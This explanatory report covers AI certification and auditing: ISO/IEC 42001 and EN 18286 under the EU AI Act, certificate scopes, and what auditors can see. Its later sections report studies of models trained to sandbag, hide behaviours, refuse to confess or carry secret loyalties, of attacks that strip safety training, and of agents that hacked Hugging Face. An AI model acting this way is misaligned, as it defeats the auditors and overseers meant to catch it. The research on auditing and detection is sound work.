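The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal. CEN's adoption of the text lets a vendor write "EN" before the number, but it does not give the standard any force under the AI Act.

The European Commission grants that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system. But it says the standard's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, so it commissioned a new standard for that article.

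In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It finds that existing international standards tend to focus on risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If the CV tool undervalues foreign qualifications, for example, the rejected applicants lose the chance of a job, but the vendor's own risk may be small because they rarely learn why they were rejected and so rarely complain.

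The JRC's contrast fits ISO 31000, ISO's general risk-management standard, much better than it fits ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, but the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers individuals and societies as well as the company.

The reply is partly right, but the two texts still differ on what the vendor must do with the result. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the vendor accept the risk under criteria it sets itself. Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor to eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and an authority can reject the vendor's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

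The JRC accepts that European standards may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants the standards to require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate to the aims of the law. Under such a standard, the CV vendor could still propose a five-point gap between men and women, but it would have to justify that figure in terms of the applicants' rights.

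### EN 18286 and the limits of its presumption

EN 18286:2026 is the standard the Commission requested for Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The presumption of conformity followed on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A week later, European Parliament Research listed it as the only harmonised standard published for the Act, with the rest still in development.

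EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in what it means by quality. Its October 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that quality can mean compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers. According to Naderi and colleagues, an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 asks whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 asks whether the provider's quality system ensures that each AI system in a defined set complies with the Act throughout its life.

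The slides also compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 element by element. They find nothing in it that corresponds to three of the duties:

- a strategy for regulatory compliance, including the conformity assessment
- the reporting of serious incidents under the Act
- communication with authorities and notified bodies

ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but a company can leave them out. Its only provision for monitoring after sale is a general evaluation of the organisation's performance. BSI sells services for both standards and so benefits when customers want both, but its comparison is consistent with the text of ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison is also fair to ISO/IEC 42001, since it reports a high overlap between the two standards on leadership, planning, competence and internal review. A certified company preparing for Article 17 would already have done much of the organisational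 work.

A certificate for EN 18286 would not be enough to show that a vendor's CV tool is lawful. The presumption of conformity extends only to the provisions of the Act that the standard aims to cover, which are listed in its Annex ZA. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* identifies Article 17 as the provision for which companies gain a clearer route to conformity. In its standardisation request, the European Commission likewise says the presumption for Articles 9 to 15 is limited to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

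The standards for those seven articles are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft for Article 9, was still out for comment in May 2026. If the high-risk duties applied today, an authority would have to presume that a vendor following EN 18286 had an adequate quality system, but not that the tool's training data were representative or its error rates acceptable. A maker of face-recognition systems could not rely on EN 18286 to assess its own product and would need a notified body, because the standards for the system requirements do not exist yet.

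The certificate is worth even less to a company whose AI is not high-risk. Article 17 does not bind such a company, so "quality" in the standard's sense has little to refer to. Naderi and colleagues warn that what the certificate attests "collapses toward an empty statement" unless the company clearly declares its baseline.

### The PIP breast implants

EU product law has relied on approved quality systems for decades, but this can fail badly, as it did with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed and approved its quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for that use. The company had hidden this from its auditors, and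 a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German courts referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 (case C-219/15) on what the medical-device directive then in force required.

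The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the product's end users, but that national law governs when a negligent body must compensate them.

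French courts reached opposite conclusions about the same audits by TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal in October 2018 and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

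The PIP case shows how much an auditor can miss in a normal examination of a quality system. PIP committed deliberate fraud, which most certified AI vendors do not, but an auditor who never has to run the CV tool could still miss a great deal. EU medical-device law has since made unannounced audits compulsory. An applicant harmed by the CV tool would probably have a weaker claim against an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier than the PIP patients had against TÜV Rheinland, because EU law gives the certifier of a voluntary standard no comparable role in protecting the public.

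### Laws outside the AI Act

Full compliance with the AI Act would not make every use of the CV tool lawful. Under the Act's recitals, a system's high-risk classification should not be read as a sign that its use is lawful under other legislation. At least three other bodies of law matter here.

Under EU employment law, an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, regardless of intent, unless the employer can justify it objectively. American law has a similar doctrine, called disparate impact. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the agent of the employers who use its tools. The CV vendor may have recorded a four-point gap between men and women as acceptable under its risk criteria, but a court would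 apply its own test. New York City also has an audit law for hiring tools.

Data protection law may restrict the ranking itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An employer who interviews only the top twenty applicants on the tool's list could well be drawing strongly on its ranking. Even a certificate issued under the GDPR's own scheme does not reduce a company's responsibility for complying (Article 42).

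Product liability is more relevant to the repair-request tool that missed gas leaks. The tool probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers sorting emergency calls but not messages to a landlord. Articles 9 to 15 might therefore never apply to it. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A tenant injured in an explosion would have to show that the tool was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker had been careless.

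### Certificates as evidence of care

A certificate can help when the legal question is whether a company took reasonable care. Courts in common-law countries generally treat compliance with an industry standard as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, the owners of two tugboats lost even though few of their competitors carried the radios that would have warned them of a storm. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A certificate could also matter under the AI Act, because authorities setting a fine have to consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken.

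Some American states have written recognised standards into statute. Ohio did so for cybersecurity in 2018, giving companies a defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. For AI, the picture is less settled:

- **Texas:** Under a law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised risk-management framework for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a plausible candidate, but the statute does not name it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not help against private lawsuits under other laws.
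- **Colorado:** The AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024 did name ISO/IEC 42001, in a defence for companies that discover and cure their own violations. The legislature postponed that act before it took effect and then reopened it, so a vendor that relies on the defence should be able to point to it in the current statute.
- **Montana:** A 2025 law directs operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider NIST's or ISO's guidance when they write a risk policy, without promising them a defence.

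These provisions concern what a company does, and a certificate is only one way of proving it. The records behind the certificate can also be evidence against the company. In a negligence claim over the missed gas leaks, the tenant's lawyer would ask for the page where a director accepted the risk.

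## Which organisation, systems and risks were covered

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to what its scope statement lists, and the company seeking it sets that scope. The certification body can discuss the scope with the company before the audit. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, this does not count as consultancy if the only purpose is to settle the scope and check that the company is ready. A vendor with ten AI products can legitimately seek a certificate that covers only one of them, so the buyer of the CV tool has to check whether the certificate covers that tool.

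### Reading a scope statement

ServiceNow, an American maker of workplace software, announced its certification in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025). In the main text, Elmer tells customers that the certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards", but the scope statement in a footnote is narrower. It limits the certificate to the management system behind ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that use the company's own models and other companies' models. The certificate applies to ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 22 August 2025. Readers can check each of these details separately.

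The legal entity matters because a certificate issued to one company in a corporate group does not automatically cover a subsidiary or a business it has just bought. ServiceNow's footnote gives only a brand name, so a customer would need the certificate itself to see which company holds it.

The footnote lists no sites either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to have an enforceable agreement covering every site in scope, but not sites outside it. If the CV vendor's certificate lists only its head office, and the team that builds the model works in another city, the auditors may never have met that team.

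The products and services in scope also determine what the auditors had to know. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to define the expertise the audit team needs for the "technical areas" in scope. These can be fields of AI, such as image recognition, or uses, such as fraud detection and healthcare. If hiring was outside the scope, the certification body had no reason to send an auditor who understood it.

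The role stated on a certificate shows which of the company's dealings with AI the auditors considered. ServiceNow's certificate covers it as a producer and provider of AI. Read literally, that leaves out the company's own use of AI, such as to sort job applicants. A buyer would worry more about a vendor of CV-screening software that was certified only as a user of AI, because the certificate would cover how the vendor's staff use other companies' tools but not the tool it sells.

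The buyer can use the version number of the Statement of Applicability to ask for the right copy. Exclusions seldom have their own field. The words "limited to" mean that some things are excluded, and the buyer can tell whether the product is one of them by checking whether the list includes it.

None of these fields shows which harms the company or its auditors considered. Brundage and colleagues want audits of the leading AI developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The CV tool has risks of all four kinds. An applicant could hide text in a CV to raise its score, the tool could rank people unfairly, a thief could steal the applications, and the same people could face rejection everywhere if most employers in a town bought the tool. The scope statement would be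 the same whether the vendor had assessed all of these risks or only one, so the buyer needs the impact assessment to find out.

### Published scopes compared

Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the certificate Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock (which gives customers access to AI models), Q Business (an office assistant), and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. The list did not include Rekognition, the AWS service that analyses images and faces. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, accurately describes the certificate as covering "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services". It also warns customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", so a CV vendor that builds its tool on Bedrock does not inherit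 the certificate.

Google's list is shorter but much broader. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", which makes it sound as if the products themselves had passed an audit. The page refers readers to a public database for the certificate, but a certificate may not contain the whole scope. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google Cloud's quality management under a different standard, ISO 9001. It limited the scope to processes for "Enterprise Customers" and put the details of products and locations in separate extracts, which a buyer with only the main certificate would not have seen.

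Microsoft has had parts of its AI business certified separately. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in its office software) and Copilot Chat as services in scope. Microsoft announced the certification of Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot separately. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that the scope has since grown to include Copilot Studio, which the overview does not list. A company's web page can lag behind its certificate, so the certificate is the safer source. Microsoft tells customers who want certification for their own use of Copilot to hire an assessor to examine their organisation and how they have set up the product.

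The public statements about Anthropic's certificate are the least specific. Anthropic (2025) announced certification for "our AI management system" without naming a product or site. It lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer plans to another page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) adds the legal entity but no scope. None of these sources shows whether the certificate covers the free version of Claude or models that Anthropic uses only internally. A customer would have to get the certificate from the company's Trust Center to find out.

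Of these five companies, only ServiceNow gives its role and the version of its Statement of Applicability in its public description, and none lists its sites.

Workday's hiring software shows why buyers should check the product list carefully. Workday lists the products that each of its certificates and reports applies to. The ISO/IEC 42001 list has eleven items, including Human Capital Management, Payroll and Talent Management, but it does not name HiredScore AI for Recruiting. HiredScore is listed under SOC 2, an accountants' report on controls over customer data. A third document, an attestation about NIST's AI risk framework, applies to the whole company, "Workday, Inc." When Workday (2025) announced its AI credentials, it quoted an assessor who praised the company's "strong AI governance program". Before relying on that praise, an employer that uses HiredScore should ask whether the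 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers it, perhaps under one of the broader headings.

### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

A reader who understands the scope exactly can still conclude too much from the findings. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it were enough to judge the whole, and they describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The riskier system may be a research model, a preview for partners, a version with different safeguards for a particular customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) mentions a 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, in which the researchers examined only one product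 because they lacked access to the others. They were open about this limit, but an employer who heard only that Pymetrics had been audited could easily assume the result covered its other products.

Configuration drift means that the audited set-up differs from the one people use. Even with the same model, different instructions, filters, tools or data sources can change what the system does. The model can change too. Neowin reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models in 2025 and has since added Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that Claude would be on by default for editing Word documents in most of the world, but off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. Unless someone changed the setting, offices in New York and Paris would use the same certified product with different models.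 The certificate may still be sound for both. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, the 2026 recertification covered supplier management and found no nonconformities, which is some evidence about how Microsoft takes on another company's model. But a test of Copilot's accuracy in Paris would not establish its accuracy in New York.

A system can also be unsafe even when its components are safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, because Boeing had updated how its control software worked with the rest of the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in how to counter the software's errors. Testing the software alone against its specification could not have revealed what the crew would do. Similarly, an AI model that refuses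 harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when another program gives it tools and splits a long job into steps that look harmless. Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls can keep it low even if the model has worrying abilities.

A company can secure its AI product without adequately protecting the secrets behind it. The public interface may have logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the trained model sits on a server that too many employees can reach. Anyone who steals the model can run it without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen. In 2024, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Such copying would fall outside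 the scope of an audit of Google's customer-facing AI products. Security reports can leave the same gap for buyers. Workday describes its SOC 2 report as covering controls for systems that contain customer data, which may not include a server that holds only a trained model.

### Research on auditing whole systems

An obvious remedy is to audit the assembled system where people use it. Davis and colleagues reviewed how far research on such audits had got. In November 2024 they searched six databases for papers that used a term for AI within three words of a term for auditing, and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. Three reviewers screened the rest and kept 58 documents on audits that covered more than the model, including how the parts of a system interact with one another, with their surroundings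 or with other systems.

About two-thirds of the 58 documents (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one. At most two (fewer than 5%) cited an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach to auditing, and only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors. Some papers claimed to audit a system but reported only measures of the model, such as the share of melanomas it caught. When one company's product used another company's general-purpose model, the papers usually dealt with the model's risks and the product's risks separately. They rarely involved the two companies working together to trace faults between the model and the product.

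These numbers describe the research literature better than they describe commercial auditing. The search used mainly academic databases, so it would have missed most of the work that firms do privately for clients, and it took place in the same month that AWS announced its certificate. More than half of the documents also didn't specify the auditor's role, so the figure for internal audits is partly inferred from how the methods were designed. Still, a buyer who asks for an audit of the whole system cannot assume that the auditor will have an established method to follow.

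### One system or the whole company

An audit of one system can yield a result that someone else can check. If an auditor reports that the CV tool shortlisted 90% of the men and 86% of the women in a particular file of applications, a second auditor using the same file, version and settings should get the same figures. A finding that a company manages its AI risks well can't be checked this way, because it depends on interviews, records and the auditor's judgement about whether staff follow the written rules when they are busy. The auditor also has to choose which of the company's many systems to examine closely.

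Brundage and colleagues nevertheless think audits of the leading AI developers should cover the whole company. They want auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Records of hardware use, for example, could reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody had mentioned to the auditor. Their argument is persuasive for companies whose most dangerous system may be one they have not released. They accept that such audits are hard to carry out, and the lowest of their four assurance levels covers only a single system.

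The argument for reviewing the whole firm is weaker when the firm sells only one CV tool. Most of the harm it could do would come through that tool, so a good test of the tool would be more useful to the buyer than a broad review of the firm. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, auditors examine an organisation, but only for the products it has put in scope, so the buyer gets neither a repeatable result nor a view of the whole company.

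### The CV tool and its three companies

Suppose the vendor's certificate does list the CV tool. The vendor licenses the underlying model from another company, and the employer sets the cut-off score for the shortlist. The auditors may have checked how the vendor chose and monitors its model supplier, but they did not audit the supplier. The supplier may have a certificate for its own management system. The employer has no certificate, and its choice of cut-off can change the outcome more than anything the auditors examined.

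To see how, suppose the tool scores each CV out of 100. Men average 60 and women 58, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 10. The share of a group that scores above a cut-off c is then

1 − Φ((c − average) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Three possible cut-offs give these results:

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap in percentage points | Women's rate as a share of men's |
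|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 90.3% | 86.4% | 3.9 | 96% |
| 60 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 84% |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 61% |

The vendor tested the tool at a cut-off of 47, which removes only the weakest applicants, and found a gap of about four points, within its limit of five. If an employer sets the cut-off at 60, the gap is well over that limit. An employer with very many applications might choose 80. The gap then shrinks to less than a point and the tool passes easily, even though a woman's chance of being shortlisted is only 61% of a man's.

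The vendor's test was accurate and its certificate may be valid, but neither covers the employer's decision. Before buying, the employer should ask the vendor to repeat the test with the model version it will supply, at the employer's intended cut-off, on applications like those the employer receives. The vendor should report both the gap and the ratio between the two rates.

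## What the auditor was able to see

An employer who commissions a fresh test of the CV tool must agree with the vendor on what the tester may examine. Suppose the tool deducts twenty points from any CV that mentions a particular trade union. A tester who can only submit CVs will find this penalty if one of them happens to name that union, while a tester who can read the source code may find it in an afternoon. The first tester could honestly report finding no such penalty even though the second describes it.

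### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of what happens between input and output, such as the probabilities the model gave to answers it did not choose. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and examine all of it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers what surrounds the model, including code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Brundage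 and colleagues extend the list to incident reports, decision logs, board minutes and interviews with staff.

Each kind supports different claims about the CV tool:

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "This version shortlisted 90% of the men and 86% of the women in our file" | "No CV triggers a hidden penalty" |
| Grey-box | "Changing only the first name lowers the probability of a shortlisting by three points, even where the decision stays the same" | "The reasons the tool gives are the ones that produced the score" |
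| White-box | "Retraining on 100 examples brings back a bias that the vendor had trained away" | "The vendor had permission to use the CVs it trained on" |
| Documents, data and staff | "The vendor knew about the gap in June and released the tool in July" | "The tool that customers use today behaves as the file describes" |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Access to documents and staff is separate, and an auditor can have plenty of it without ever running the system, as may happen in an audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Outside evaluators of the leading AI models have mostly been able to run many queries but have seen few documents.

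Writers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's reasoning text, the working it writes out before it answers, as grey-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow for it under black-box access. Casper and colleagues treat retraining as a white-box technique, but Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box access. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor received, because the term "grey-box access" alone does not make this clear.

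### The argument against relying on queries

By early 2024 several AI developers had invited outsiders to test their models, but as far as the public knew, the outsiders had worked almost entirely through queries. Casper and colleagues argued that query access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason was that a query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without assumptions about untested inputs. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and will miss any failure that occurs only on others.

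An auditor who can only send queries also has trouble studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. A business that runs the same model without the filter might get the instructions. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the system to answer them well without removing the underlying fault.

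With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more systematically. The gradients show which small changes to an input push the output furthest towards a failure, and software can make those changes step by step. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them this way on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then showing that they also worked on the closed ones. An auditor can also retrain the model to test whether a harmful ability is gone or merely dormant. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

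They illustrate the value of seeing inside a model with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which the model did not pander, but it might pander in the next one. An auditor who can read the model's activations could try to use classifiers to tell from them whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on, and the auditor would have much stronger evidence that it does not pander. The authors accept that such methods are still imperfect.

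Documents and data help auditors trace a fault to its cause. For example, people who examined some widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Outside auditors can also use internal test results to see what the developer has already checked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query a system, as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence of how the system itself behaves. Such tests work on any type of model and pose less risk of leaks. The paper's position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who wanted auditors to have other access in addition to queries, but it counts against audits that consist only of paperwork.

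### Experiments that compare access

Casper and colleagues reviewed auditing techniques but did not measure how much more auditors find with more access. Since then, researchers have planted faults in models and had auditors with different levels of access look for them.

Seeing the weights gave no advantage in one of the most direct comparisons, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang trained small neural networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. For one network, they lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, as if some of their deaths had gone unrecorded. They then had an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, audit the network using a calculation tool. In three runs the tool exposed the weights, and in three it returned only the network's predictions. Astra found the affected group all six times. On a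 sound network, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three without them. When it had the weights but no calculation tool, it found the group in at most two of three runs.

A second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used real records from a trial of stroke patients. With queries alone, Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Astra was given access to the weights of only two networks, neither of which had a planted flaw. With that access, its description of them accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries.

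These models take at most 25 inputs, so an auditor with a computer can explore them thoroughly. If the CV tool scores applicants on twenty fixed fields, queries may reveal most of what it does. If it reads free text, there are far too many possible CVs to test, and experiments on language models are a better guide.

The largest of these is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the versions not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if at least one was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with black-box tools in which a helper model wrote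 many varied prompts for it, and the most successful of these tools raised the rate to 58.0%.

White-box tools helped less, and only with some models. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, led it to report faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could miss the right clue even when a tool produced it. Their results therefore show what one fairly weak AI investigator could do with current tools, which may be much less than could be learned from the weights.

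Human auditors have also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received five models, two of which had been trained to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. After up to 160 person-hours of querying the models and examining their activations, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When they were given up to 80 more hours and allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved a normal model too, which made that model look as if it had been sandbagging. Even counting an earlier practice round, the study covered only ten models and one team of auditors,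 so Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often each method would succeed.

Training data can reveal more than the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave language models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Auditors questioned the models in five ways and detected nothing until they knew whom the models favoured. The researchers then had an AI monitor read 100 conversations from a training set in which one in eight was a planted example. It gave seven conversations its highest rating for concern, and five of those were planted. When planted examples made up about 3% of the data, one of the three top-rated conversations was planted, which would still have been enough to prompt an investigation. The researchers did not test white-box methods, and they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data as well.

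Access to records does not guarantee that auditors will find problems either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had the reports and logs of research projects, and some of the projects contained sabotage. Over 104 audits, they scored 0.588 at detecting it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

So far, the experiments support Casper and colleagues on the value of training data and, more tentatively, of retraining. They give much less support to the idea that seeing the weights helps an auditor find more in practice. They do not weaken the logical point that queries alone cannot rule out a hidden fault. A buyer of the CV tool who can negotiate only one extra kind of access should probably choose the training data, and should make sure the auditor has enough time and computing power to use it.

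### What outside evaluators get in practice

The appendices to Brundage and colleagues' paper describe access to the leading AI models as of January 2026. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before a launch. They almost never saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. In the deepest arrangements Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators still worked by querying the model, but they also got some reasoning text, limited internal documents, versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company.

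Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An auditor who tests only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Even query access can be poor. Evaluators have faced very low query limits, faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and developers who updated the model halfway through. Some providers switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Companies often declined to rule out training on the test questions, which could make the next evaluation worthless.

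Auditors also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In other cases, evaluators have had more than 20 working days. With more time, an evaluator can design tests for the particular model, find errors in those tests and run them again.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to the Code's own terms:

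| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" |

On this reading, a company could truthfully claim to follow best practice after giving evaluators nothing but queries and a short briefing.

Some evaluators have had deeper access since January. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this access included the models' raw reasoning text. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented.

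Investigators got another kind of access after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have more access in future cases, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

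### Developers' objections

Developers have reasons to refuse auditors deeper access. It could make a model's weights easier to steal. Even limited access can leak secrets, because an outsider can work out part of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. Evaluators may learn ways around a safety filter that would be useful to criminals. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Training data and usage logs can contain personal information, and privacy law may restrict who sees them. Supervising auditors also takes time that staff may not have.

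Casper and colleagues reply that auditors need not be a greater risk than a developer's own employees. Developers regularly hire researchers from one another, so an employee may be more likely than an auditor to take know-how to a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties already bind financial auditors, who see very sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and suggest temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and one staff member to coordinate the work.

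Other safeguards let auditors examine material without taking it away:

| Method | How it works | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Auditors work at the developer's premises under its security rules | Used: METR and Redwood Research staff at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Restricted team | A few people see the secrets and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict | Used in company mergers; proposed for AI audits |
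| Staged access | The auditor runs approved operations through an interface, or develops tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one | Partly used: OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights; the mock-model version is a proposal |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the test and hides the model from the auditor and the test from the developer | Piloted on small systems |
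| Cryptographic proof | The developer proves a claim about the model without revealing the model | Proposed; still too slow for large models |

Staged access could solve the CV vendor's privacy problem. The vendor trained its tool on real people's applications, which it may not be allowed to share. The auditor could write a program that counts how many of those applications came from women, from people over 50 and from people with foreign qualifications. The vendor would run it and return only the totals. The auditor would still need a way to check that the vendor had run the program on the right data.

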